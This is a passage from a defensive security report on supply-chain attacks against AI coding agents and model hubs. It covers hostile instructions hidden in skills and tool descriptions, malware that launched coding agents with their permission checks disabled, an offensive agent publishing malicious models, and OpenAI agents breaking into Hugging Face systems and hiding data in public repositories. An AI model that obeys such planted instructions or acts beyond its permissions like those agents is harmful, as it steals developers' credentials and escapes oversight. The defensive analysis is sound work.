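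The rule has to cover every way an installation can run code. In August 2026, attackers published a malicious release of a JavaScript package that generates code for web applications. Kennedy (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen, spreads across npm, RubyGems, and PyPI*, found that the release used three separate triggers to run code during installation. It also had a valid provenance attestation, so it would have passed a check of its signed origin.

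Hostile code can also run only when the program uses the package, as PromptMink's did. The agent will normally run the tests right after installing, so blocking install scripts may delay such an attack by only a few seconds. Blocking them helps most on machines that install packages without running them. Everywhere else, the sandbox still has to contain the damage.

### Route installations through a filtered mirror

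Installation rules set on each laptop are easy to forget, and an agent may be able to change them. A mirror, the package server between the sandbox and the public registries, puts the rules in one place. It can block known malware, unapproved new package names, and releases that are too recent, and it records which agent installed what.

Many mirrors also scan packages, but scans miss some malicious ones. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that had been running since 25 September. The attackers split the malicious code between two packages from different accounts, and it stayed inactive until it found signs of a real developer's project. A scanner that examined either package alone would find nothing harmful. Testing packages together, inside a copy of a real project, would have a better chance of catching the attack, though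 it is slower and attackers can adapt to that too.

A mirror can prolong an attack by keeping copies of releases that the registry has withdrawn. In the September 2025 outbreak of a self-spreading npm worm, some malicious packages were available for six or seven hours. Safety's *"Shai-Hulud" NPM attack runs malicious GitHub Action* reported new victims 17 hours after publication and attributed them partly to cached packages. The mirror should therefore check often for withdrawn releases and delete its copies of them.

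### Wait before installing new releases

A cooldown leaves time for scanners, researchers and other users to find a bad release before the company installs it. If somebody finds and withdraws a malicious release *d* hours after it is published, and the cooldown lasts *c* hours, the company can install that release for *d* − *c* hours, or not at all if *c* is at least as long as *d*. The cooldown also delays every urgent fix by *c* hours.

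| Cooldown | Exposure to a release withdrawn after 8 hours | Exposure to a release found after 7 days | Delay to an urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 168 hours | None |
| 1 day | None | 144 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 days | None | 96 hours | 72 hours |
| 7 days | None | None, but only just | 168 hours |

A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious Cline release, which was available for about eight hours (see "Protecting the build and release pipeline"). Datadog Security Labs says even one day would have blocked the axios attack. But three days is too short for a release that stays undetected for a week, and no practical wait would have stopped PromptMink, whose main malicious package was still on npm more than five months after it first appeared. Cooldowns work best against attacks on popular packages, because many people watch them.

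Few projects use cooldowns so far. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using GitHub's update tool had set one by the end of April 2026. Most of the 135 chose seven days, and none had dropped the feature. Defaults may affect adoption more than persuasion does. Renovate, another update tool, includes a three-day wait for npm packages in its recommended settings (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*).

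A cooldown in an update tool doesn't apply when an agent runs the install command itself. The company also needs a cooldown in the package manager (npm has supported this since February 2026) or, preferably, on the mirror, where the agent can't turn it off.

YUL's rule conflicts with this advice because it sends agents to the newest release. If a registry listed a malicious release as the newest, YUL would direct the agent to it within minutes of publication. Changing the rule to require the newest release that has completed the cooldown would resolve the conflict.

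### Let security fixes through sooner

The main objection to cooldowns is that they also delay fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to work out the flaw, and capable models are making that work faster. A 72-hour wait is incompatible with Haigh's advice to fix internet-connected systems within hours. YUL's researchers also complain that cooldowns keep projects on old versions longer, and cite an argument that projects should update faster because the number of vulnerabilities is growing.

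For most companies, though, three days is a small part of the delay. YUL cites a Datadog report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. A company that updates twice a year won't become much safer by dropping its cooldown.

Other critics object to cooldowns themselves. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait rely on those who don't to discover the malware. He would rather have registries hold every upload in a queue before releasing it. This would be fairer and would protect people who never change a setting, but a company can't introduce it alone. The free-rider problem is also smaller to the extent that scanners, rather than victims, find the malware. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a delay doesn't identify malicious behaviour, and accepts a short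 one only as a fallback. Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases instead, but the criticism is fair.

The case for waiting three days is still strong for ordinary updates, which rarely lose value in that time. Willison answers the objection that waiting delays security fixes by recommending that developers watch security advisories closely. A company can let a release skip the wait if it fixes a flaw that a published advisory reports in a version the company uses.

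The exception needs limits, because attackers could disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix. The mirror should look for the advisory in a separate database, such as GitHub's, rather than rely on the agent's claim of urgency or on release notes, which anyone who controls the publisher's account can write. It should admit only the version that the database lists as the fix. A person should then approve that version and its hash, after comparing the code with the previous release if time allows.

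How quickly to use the exception depends on the flaw. When attackers can reach the vulnerable code from the internet, three days of exposure is probably a bigger risk than the small chance that the fix is malicious. A fix for a tool that runs only inside the agent's sandbox can usually wait the full three days.

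## Checking the skills, tool servers and editor extensions an agent loads

A company that checks every package can still be attacked through what it adds to the agent. Suppose it gives the bug-fixing agent a skill for writing tests and a tool server for the issue tracker. Its engineers also install an editor extension, which lets them use an agent inside the program where they write code. The model reads the skill and the tool server's descriptions alongside its instructions, so one hostile sentence in either can do as much harm as hostile code.

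### Harmful instructions in plain text

A skill's main file is mostly ordinary prose, and a sentence in it could ask the agent to copy a settings file into every pull request "for debugging". A scanner that looks for malicious code would find none, because the agent does the copying itself, with permissions it already has. The text can also direct the agent to harmful content hosted elsewhere. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 summary in which CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

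Other skills change the agent in ways that outlast a single job. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes one that kept itself running through the agent's hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments. A check of only the operating system's start-up programs would have missed it. Another skill used a script to rewrite the agent's prompt and give it a new role.

These cases are unusual so far. *MalSkillBench* classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and most are familiar supply-chain attacks in a new format. Ordinary malware scanning is therefore still worthwhile, but it isn't enough on its own.

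A tool server can change after somebody has approved it. When the harness connects, the server sends a description of each tool, which the harness passes to the model. The server can later send a different description, and its settings can also change. In August 2025, researchers at Check Point disclosed MCPoison, a flaw in the AI code editor Cursor that let an attacker alter an approved tool server's settings without triggering a new request for approval. They had told Cursor in July, and according to the security company Tenable, nobody had exploited the flaw before then.

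Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents in isolation, had a similar weakness until a patch on 30 November 2026. The product keeps credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, but Kennedy found that a change to a third-party "agent kit" could send those credentials to destinations the developer had not approved. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* lists 13 affected integrations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and reports no confirmed widespread exploitation.

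Editor extensions are closer to ordinary packages, since the danger is usually in their code. But they run with the developer's full permissions, and many editors update them automatically.

### How many skills are malicious

Several groups audited skill marketplaces in 2026, with very different results. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour. *MalSkills* (2026) reports an automated scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, after which two researchers checked every flagged skill by hand. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned three marketplaces and separated skills that hid their purpose from openly offensive tools, such as those for security testing. The highest figure, more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, comes from Cisco, as cited in *SKILLLITE*.

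| Audit | Skills examined | Found malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 with a hidden purpose | 0.06% |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub only | Over 800 | About 20% |

If a company picked 20 skills at random, its chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 5% at the *MalSkills* rate and about 99% at Cisco's. Companies don't choose skills at random, so these figures don't predict their actual risk.

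Much of the difference probably comes from where and when each group looked. Cisco's figures imply a registry of only about 4,000 skills, so a few attackers who each upload many skills could account for a large share of them. A single actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The *Technical Report* (2026) on a scan of an older copy of ClawHub describes attackers uploading many skills at once and republishing the same skill under new names. Its researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills but did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

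The low figures may be underestimates. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which looked for vulnerabilities in 31,132 skills, warns that marketplaces tend to remove malicious skills before anyone can collect them. The count of 82 is probably a minimum too, since people reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills.

False alarms are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on a scanner. The two *MalSkills* reviewers rejected 220 of the 620 flagged skills, or 35%. The marketplaces' own scanners flag far more skills. According to *Context Matters* (2026), they report 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Even if a fifth of ClawHub's skills were malicious and its scanner caught every one, more than half of its warnings would be about harmless skills. "Suspicious" may include skills that are only carelessly written, but users who see warnings on nearly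 half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

### Nx: malware that used the victim's own agent

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. The malware looked for AI command-line tools on victims' machines, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini, and ran them with their permission checks switched off and a plain-English prompt to find files likely to contain secrets. It then uploaded the stolen data to public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

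The malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could have searched the files itself. Using an agent mostly saved the attackers from writing the search code, and left less code that a scanner would recognise. The harness's approval prompts gave no protection because the malware started the agent in a mode that skips them. Administrators should disable that mode where the harness allows it.

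In a lab test described in Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026), researchers at the security company Darktrace used stolen credentials to send Claude Code tasks through a memory feature of Anthropic's platform. They had it upload a 1 GB file to Anthropic's servers. All the traffic went to the address the agent normally uses, so an allowlist of destinations would have permitted it. Darktrace has not seen criminals do this, and the attacker first needs control of a developer's machine. A standard API key gave access to the memory feature but an OAuth login did not, which is a good reason to prefer OAuth.

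### SANDWORM_MODE: a rogue tool server in the settings

In February 2026 the security company Socket found at least 19 malicious npm packages with names similar to those of real packages. Some imitated Claude Code and OpenClaw. The campaign, which Socket called SANDWORM_MODE, stole credentials and used them to spread to the victim's other projects and packages.

The malware also added a tool server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and several other assistants. The server offered three tools that looked harmless, but The Hacker News reports that each tool's description contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to read the developer's keys and password files and collect them in a folder for later theft. The malware had already searched for many of these secrets directly, so the tool server was a second way to get them. Reports of the campaign don't mention any assistant that obeyed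 the instructions.

On developers' machines, this part of the attack didn't begin until 48 to 96 hours after installation, so a short test of the package would have missed it. On build machines it began immediately, probably because those machines often exist for only a few minutes.

npm deleted the packages, and Cloudflare and GitHub shut down the infrastructure and accounts behind them. But deleting a package from a laptop doesn't undo changes that it made elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* passes on Socket's advice to look for unknown tool servers in the assistants' settings and unfamiliar scripts in the hooks of Git, the program that tracks changes to code.

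### Cursor: a genuine listing with a false file

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it. The extension ran its hostile code as soon as the editor loaded it and tried to give the attackers lasting remote access to the machine.

Cursor's incident report of 13 November traces the attack to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Fireworks had exposed an access key Cursor had issued to it. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attackers used the key to copy records of old coding-agent sessions, some of which contained credentials. They used these credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal tools, where they found more credentials. Cursor noticed unusual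 activity and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attackers already held one that let them publish to the marketplace, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.

They used it to put the false extension directly into the cache that the marketplace serves downloads from. Anthropic's publishing account was never involved, so the publisher's name on the listing was correct. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real". If Anthropic had signed the extension with its own key and the editor had checked the signature, the check would probably have exposed the swap.

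The attackers also made mistakes, and remote access failed on most Macs and Windows machines, partly because turning it on required administrator rights. The code still sent them the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like keys or passwords, which would have let them identify machines worth returning to. Uninstalling the extension may leave its other scripts running, so Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines and replace every credential accessible from them.

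### Keep an approved list

A company should keep a list of the skills, tool servers and extensions its agents may load, and use the harness and editor settings to block everything else. Each entry needs the full publisher name rather than a short name, along with the source, the exact version and the name of whoever approved it. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes how Cursor and other editors recommended extensions under publisher names that nobody had registered on Open VSX, the marketplace they used. Anyone could have claimed those names and received the installations.

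It is often safest for a company to write its own skill instead of loading someone else's. Many skills contain a page or two of advice that an engineer could write in an afternoon, and no outside publisher can change a skill written in-house.

### Read the text as well as the code

The reviewer should read the skill's instructions, its scripts and the full description of every tool as raw text, because a formatted page can hide comments. The most suspicious passages tell the agent to keep something from the user, open credentials, change its own settings or download further instructions. A download instruction is a good reason to refuse a skill even if the linked page is harmless now, because the page's owner can change it later.

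A second model without tools can help with long files (see "Setting an agent's permissions and confining it"), but a person should read whatever it flags. For the bug-fixing agent, the reviewer would also check whether each instruction relates to writing tests, which would expose an unrelated request even if it were politely worded.

### Pin versions and approve every change

The company should store its own copy of each approved skill and record a hash of it. It should also fix the version of each extension and turn off automatic updates. A three-day cooldown would have kept the fake Claude Code extension off the company's machines, because Cursor removed it after 11 hours. As with packages, there should be a faster process for security fixes.

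The harness should save the approved descriptions and settings for each tool server and compare them with the current ones every time it connects. If a word has changed, the harness should block the server until someone has seen the old and new versions side by side. The approval also has to cover the command that starts the server and the destinations that receive credentials, as the Cursor and Docker flaws showed. Trivial edits will stop some jobs, which is annoying but tolerable if the list of servers is short.

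The comparison works less well for a tool server on somebody else's computer, because the company can't inspect the code and the operator can change what the server does without changing its description. The company should send such a server only data it would be willing to give the operator.

### Protect the agent's settings files

Malware that can edit an agent's settings can add tool servers, weaken permissions or create hooks. The TanStack malware also planted hooks in coding tools (see "Protecting the build and release pipeline"). The company should therefore keep the bug-fixing agent's settings outside its sandbox's writable folders, under an account the agent can't use. On laptops, where developers need to change some settings, the company can enforce the important ones centrally and raise an alert when a new tool server or hook appears.

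A project can include its own agent settings, so just opening a stranger's project may be dangerous. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* describes three flaws of this kind, which Anthropic has since fixed. In one, a project's settings could make Claude Code send the user's API key to an attacker's server before any warning appeared. Engineers should open unfamiliar projects only in a sandbox without real credentials, and reviewers should treat changes to an agent's settings in a pull request as code changes.

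### Give each tool server its own limits

Each tool server should run in its own container, with its own credential and list of permitted destinations. In the example, the issue-tracker server needs to read reports and post comments. It doesn't need the source code, and it should be able to contact only the tracker. If the server is malicious, the attacker gets the bug reports but not the 40 repositories.

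These limits don't stop one server from affecting how the agent uses another. The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so a hostile tracker server's description could include an instruction to fetch a file with a different tool. Loading only the servers that a job needs reduces this risk. Extensions are harder to separate because they usually share the editor's permissions, so the company may have to run the whole editor in a virtual machine.

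### Marketplace checks and who should pay for review

Publisher verification works best against impostors, who are common. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake appeared fourth in Open VSX's search results and the real extension eighth. A second fake that replaced it imitated the real developer's name by using a capital "I" for a lowercase "l", which look the same in Cursor. A verified badge would have helped against these fakes, but it wouldn't have helped Cursor's users in October, and it can't show whether an honest publisher wrote a skill carelessly.

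Marketplace scans catch only some malicious skills. Three of the registries in the *MalSkills* audit claimed to have security checks, yet the researchers found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in them. Listings can also be false. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* describes extensions whose pages promised that data from build systems stayed on the machine, but the code sent it elsewhere. Sharma prefers to monitor what an extension does, since a coding tool has no reason to plant login keys. This would catch attacks that listings don't reveal, but only once the code is running.

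Marketplaces should pay for most of the first review, because one review there protects every user. If reading a skill takes 15 minutes, a company with 20 skills needs five hours, and a thousand companies using the same 20 would spend 5,000 hours repeating the same work. A marketplace could check all 620 skills flagged in the *MalSkills* scan in 155 hours. Reading all 150,000 would take 37,500 hours, about a year's work for 20 people, so full human review of every upload is unrealistic without a fee or a much smaller catalogue.

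Outside researchers now do much of this checking. Marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills reported in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, so they do act on outside reports. They could reasonably do more of the searching themselves and make new publishers wait before their skills become public.

The company still has to make its own decisions about access, at its own expense, because marketplace operators can't know whether a hospital or a bank would accept a skill that sends error logs to its publisher. A team that can't spare 15 minutes to read a skill shouldn't load it into an agent that can change the team's code.

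## Using and hosting models and datasets safely

The developer of the note-taking program needs a model that compares notes by meaning, and her agent can find many on Hugging Face. Some precautions for packages, such as fixing the version and checking the publisher, also work for models. But a model file that seems to hold only numbers may also contain code, and an attacker may have chosen the numbers to make the model misbehave.

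### How loading a model can run code

Weights saved in Python's pickle format include instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine. PyTorch has blocked such instructions by default since version 2.6, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Older versions still run them, as do newer ones with the restriction turned off.

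Python files in the repository can also carry malicious code. The loading library normally ignores them unless the user allows remote code. A person may hesitate to do that, but an agent may turn the option on and retry if loading fails with an error about remote code. The developer should block remote code somewhere the agent can't change, for example by setting her company's mirror to withhold Python files that come from unapproved repositories.

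Many language models also come with a chat template, a short text with rules for formatting a conversation the way the model expects. Software that processes the template without safeguards can run code hidden in it. Hugging Face's main loading library, Transformers, restricts what a template can do, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers for running models don't.

A flaw in a library can let remote code run even when the user has turned it off. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three such flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library checked for custom code and downloaded the files at different times, so it could miss code that appeared only in the download. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws in early May, about three months before researchers at Zafran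 Labs published their analysis. Updating fixes these flaws, but turning off remote code won't stop the next one of this kind, which is a good reason to load unfamiliar models in a sandbox.

### What safetensors does and doesn't prevent

Safetensors is a format that stores only tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights, along with metadata such as each array's name and shape. The format has no place for instructions, so the loader only copies the numbers into memory. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends formats like this over relying on scanners, and for weights that is clearly right, because a scanner has to recognise each malicious pickle.

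Safetensors protects only the weights file, but a repository usually contains other files, which can include malicious Python code or a malicious template. The program that loads the model may also have bugs.

Problems with GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, show why the other contents matter. A GGUF file holds weights and metadata, which can include a chat template. A security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than three million Hugging Face repositories and found malware in five models advertised as "uncensored", according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. One account had published two of them, on 14 and 16 November 2026. Both files had malware after the end of the model data, but nothing ran it at first, so someone testing the original files would have seen nothing happen. On 26 November the publisher updated the templates,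 and the malware then ran when an application read the new version. It sent saved browser passwords to the attacker and mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

Safetensors also can't protect against weights altered to change the model's behaviour. An attacker could train a coding model to write a weak password check whenever a particular company's name appears in the project. The file would be valid and would contain nothing that a malware scanner looks for.

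In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Rohit Valia, chief executive of the AI security company Tumeryk, advises companies to test open models for changed behaviour as well as for flaws in code. He promotes trust scores for models, so he has an interest in the advice, but the risk is real. Testing works best when the company can ask the original model and the new version the same questions. It works poorly against a change triggered only by a rare phrase, because the tester would have to guess the phrase.

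The harm from altered weights depends on the model's job. In the note-taking program's model, they would mostly produce bad search results, but in a coding agent's model they could put a weakness into every program the agent works on. A company should therefore be much stricter about where the coding agent's model comes from, and keep reviewing the code the agent writes.

### How much a scan can tell a user

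According to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, Hugging Face checks every repository and every change for known malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked secrets. These checks are useful, but a search for known malware can't recognise new malware, and a pickle scanner doesn't help with repositories that contain no pickle files. Scanning the uploaded files also can't show what they will download later.

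False alarms are hard to avoid because malicious models are rare among the millions on the hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged only one repository in a thousand would raise about 3,000 false alarms across three million repositories, compared with the five malicious models Düzgün found. The true number of malicious models is probably higher, since his scan could have missed some, but harmless repositories would still vastly outnumber them.

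Custom code makes malicious models even harder to detect. Legitimate models with unusual designs also need their own Python files, so the presence of code isn't enough to classify a model as malicious. A warning is a good reason to read the files before loading them, but the lack of one is little reason to be less careful.

### The fake OpenAI privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the AI security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of it on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run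 a script.

The script printed fake training results while it fetched malware in the background. On Windows, the malware stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without showing an error.

The fake model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown for the downloads. Downloading the model did not infect a computer unless someone also ran the script on Windows. The number of victims is unknown and may be a small fraction of 244,000.

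Neither safetensors nor the remote-code setting would have protected users who followed the model's set-up instructions, because they ran the script directly. Checking the publisher would have helped, since OpenAI's pages would not have led to the Open-OSS account. An agent that chose the model by popularity and followed the same instructions could easily have been compromised, although HiddenLayer reports no such case.

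HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded by another account on 24 April, with nearly identical malicious code. Some used the names of well-known models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their malicious file had a different hash from the one in the fake privacy filter, so a search for exact copies would not have connected them. But both files fetched their commands from the same web address. A hub that removes a malicious model should therefore search for shared addresses and similar code as well as identical files.

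### ARTEX: an agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November 2026, somebody used an AI agent to publish a malicious model on Hugging Face. JFrog, the company whose package proxy OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, investigated the case. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog is highly confident that the agent was ARTEX, which is built for offensive security work, and that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

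The repository looked like a modified version of a small Llama model, but it held code for stealing credentials instead of working weights. The agent hid the code in Python and pickle files and also tried to run code through the chat template. The code sent whatever it stole to a repository the attacker had created on Hugging Face.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The test worked, and as a result the agent published its own OpenAI key, database password and task list. The leaked material showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, so this was unlikely to be a harmless experiment. The leak also provided unusually good evidence that an agent was involved, since investigators normally see only the finished malware.

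The agent then uploaded nine deliberately malformed repositories to test how a loader handled them. About five hours after the first model, it published a second, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. This model searched for files and settings that seem to belong to one particular platform for running models, so the attacker may have been targeting a specific company.

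Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from real victims in the places where the malware would have put it. The quick removal probably helped, although the attack also depended on users who had turned protections off or never had them. Leaving remote code off, running a current version of PyTorch and using the template restrictions in Transformers would together have blocked the first model's three routes.

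### Download and test a model before using it

A developer looking for a model or dataset can start from the publisher's own website and follow its link to the hub. Likes, downloads and trending position are unreliable guides because attackers can inflate them. A verified badge helps confirm who controls the account.

She should then choose safetensors weights and leave remote code off. If the model can't work without its Python files, somebody has to review them first, as they would a proposed change to the program. There are usually other models for a search feature, so picking one that needs no custom code may take less time.

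Next she should pin the exact revision, because a repository's default branch can change at any time, while a revision's identifier always refers to the same files. Pinning an early revision would have kept the template update out of the two GGUF models, but it would not have stopped the fake privacy filter, which fetched its commands from outside the repository. The company should also store its own copy of the files with their hashes and have a person approve any update.

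Some publishers use a private key to sign the hashes of their model files, and the user's software checks the signature with the matching public key. This would protect users if a thief stole a publisher's upload token, as long as the signing key was kept elsewhere. The user tokens that the July agents found would not have let them forge such a signature. But the user has to get the public key from a source she already trusts, because the people behind the fake privacy filter could easily have signed their files with their own key.

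The developer should first load the model in a sandbox without credentials or network access. She downloads the files, moves them into the sandbox, and runs the model on a few invented notes. If the process tries to open a connection or read files outside its folder, she should reject the model. A model that does neither may still be malicious, because the privacy-filter malware looked for signs of a virtual machine and the GGUF models were harmless until an update. The finished program should therefore keep running the model with as little access as possible.

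| Precaution | Fake privacy filter | First ARTEX model | The two GGUF models | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors weights | No help | Blocks the pickle files only | Avoids the GGUF file | No help |
| Remote code off | No help | Blocks the Python files | No help | No help |
| Pinned revision | No help | No help | Helps if pinned before 26 November | Blocks later changes only |
| Known publisher | Blocks it | Blocks it | Probably blocks them | Helps if the publisher is honest |
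| First load without credentials or network | Stops the malware from arriving | Leaves nothing to steal or send | Protects that load only | No help |

Checking the publisher is the most useful step in all four cases and takes a minute or two. An agent choosing from search results is most likely to skip this step, so the company should keep a list of publishers whose models its agents may download.

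Servers that load models have to download from the hub but rarely need to upload to it, so their uploads should also be limited. The ARTEX malware sent stolen data to Hugging Face, and an ordinary list of permitted destinations would have allowed that traffic. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads at the network proxy while leaving downloads open.

The same precautions apply to datasets. trackr.live recommends Parquet, a format for tables, over datasets that need a script to load them.

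### Process uploads as hostile code

A hub has to open strangers' files to scan them and show previews. Chizhik's *Hugging Face Hacked* (2026) argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and should protect it like a build machine. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that teams tend to treat data pipelines as plumbing, and that these pipelines get almost no security scrutiny.

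The safest arrangement is to give each upload its own temporary virtual machine that holds no other uploads or company credentials and can return only a preview. An attacker who took control of the machine would gain little beyond the file they had uploaded. In July, by contrast, Hugging Face's workers held production credentials.

The worker should also refuse any dataset whose settings point to files outside the upload. According to noze, Hugging Face filtered the locations from which a dataset could load data, but the filter covered web addresses and missed files on the worker. The operator needs to test both kinds of location whenever the code changes.

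Forkast concludes that network controls won't protect an operator when the weakness is in local processing. That is true of the first file the agents read, but tight network limits could have interrupted several of their later steps.

### Hugging Face's repairs after July

Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses in its dataset processing and rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised. In its disclosure, it also reports issuing new credentials, tightening the rules for what may start in its clusters, and speeding up its alert system so that it contacts staff within minutes on any day of the week.

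Two later repairs probably matter more, because they would also limit an attack through an undiscovered flaw. Forkast reports that Hugging Face blocked its workloads from reaching the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a program can collect credentials for the machine it runs on. Hugging Face also replaced a credential that worked across several clusters with a separate one for each cluster. The old credential had administrator rights because of a configuration error, according to noze, and it let the agents break into one cluster and then take control of several.

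By November the company had also started renewing its administrators' tokens more often and had tightened its network controls, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. These changes are sensible, but the public evidence for them is the company's own description. An operator copying the list should also remove production credentials from preview workers, a step none of these accounts mentions.

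Hugging Face has since launched Nightwatch, an automated service that monitors a company's activity on the hub for signs of stolen accounts or tokens. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable* reports that the service draws on Hugging Face's experience in July. In one published example, an account makes a private dataset public from Singapore eight minutes after logging in from Paris. The service costs extra and is available only to Enterprise customers, partly because constant monitoring by AI models is expensive. Small publishers, whose models may have just as many users, don't get the same protection.

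### Revoke leaked tokens

A leaked upload token endangers everyone who uses its owner's models. Hugging Face has scanned for leaked secrets for years, and it announced a partnership with the makers of TruffleHog, a tool that finds secrets and checks whether they still work (Hugging Face, 2024). TechTarget reported that Hugging Face also improved its ability to find and cancel leaked tokens after a break-in in 2024. Yet in July 2026 an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset, so either the scans had missed them or nobody had cancelled them.

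A hub can cancel its own leaked tokens without waiting for the owner to reply. This will sometimes break a legitimate job, but the owner can create a new token in minutes, whereas an attacker with the old one could change a model that thousands of people load. If the leaked key is for another company's service, the hub can hide the file containing the key and alert the owner and the service.

Publishers can avoid the problem by not storing a token. Since 8 June 2026, automated jobs on GitHub, GitLab and other systems have been able to publish to the hub with a temporary identity, according to Hugging Face (2026). This is the hub's version of trusted publishing (see "Protecting the build and release pipeline"). It doesn't help publishers who upload by hand, so the hub should also encourage tokens that work on only one repository.

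### Stop attackers from using the hub as a relay

Attackers also use hubs to store tools and move stolen data, because many companies already allow connections to them. In April 2026 JFrog found an npm package that downloaded malware from Hugging Face and uploaded stolen data to it, according to VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face for both payload delivery and stolen-data*. The ARTEX agent used Hugging Face in a similar way seven months later.

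In July, OpenAI's agents did the same with public datasets on the hub. noze reports that when a direct connection failed, they also sent traffic through a Space that forwarded requests for anyone. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security company, describes two of these public repositories. The company counted 544 objects and retrieved 510. The files had arrived in under nine hours on 11 and 12 July, and included working credentials that anyone could have copied at the time, among them a database credential with no expiry date.

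Deleting the repositories did not remove every copy. Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying researchers could still download them. A hub that uses an outside scanner should know who can access the files it submits, and have a way to withdraw any that turn out to contain someone's secrets.

This use is hard to detect from the files alone, since honest publishers also upload large amounts of compressed data. Account behaviour gives better clues, such as a new account making dozens of small uploads an hour from a rented server. The hub can slow such an account down while somebody checks it. If a Space fetches web pages for its visitors, the hub can also require it to list the sites it needs.

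### Limits on new accounts and the cost to honest publishers

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, accepts that an open hub has to be permissive and will attract some troublemakers. According to Clubic, she worries that repeated attacks could push hubs to let only verified members publish, or to check developers' profiles before giving them certain features. Independent researchers and hobbyists would then find it harder to take part. The pressure on hubs is considerable, since the security company Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported intrusions in October 2026 alone.

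Identity checks for every publisher would have made the fake privacy filter and the ARTEX models harder to publish. They would not have stopped someone with a stolen token, who would appear to be the verified owner. They would also exclude honest people who can't or don't want to prove who they are, including some pseudonymous researchers.

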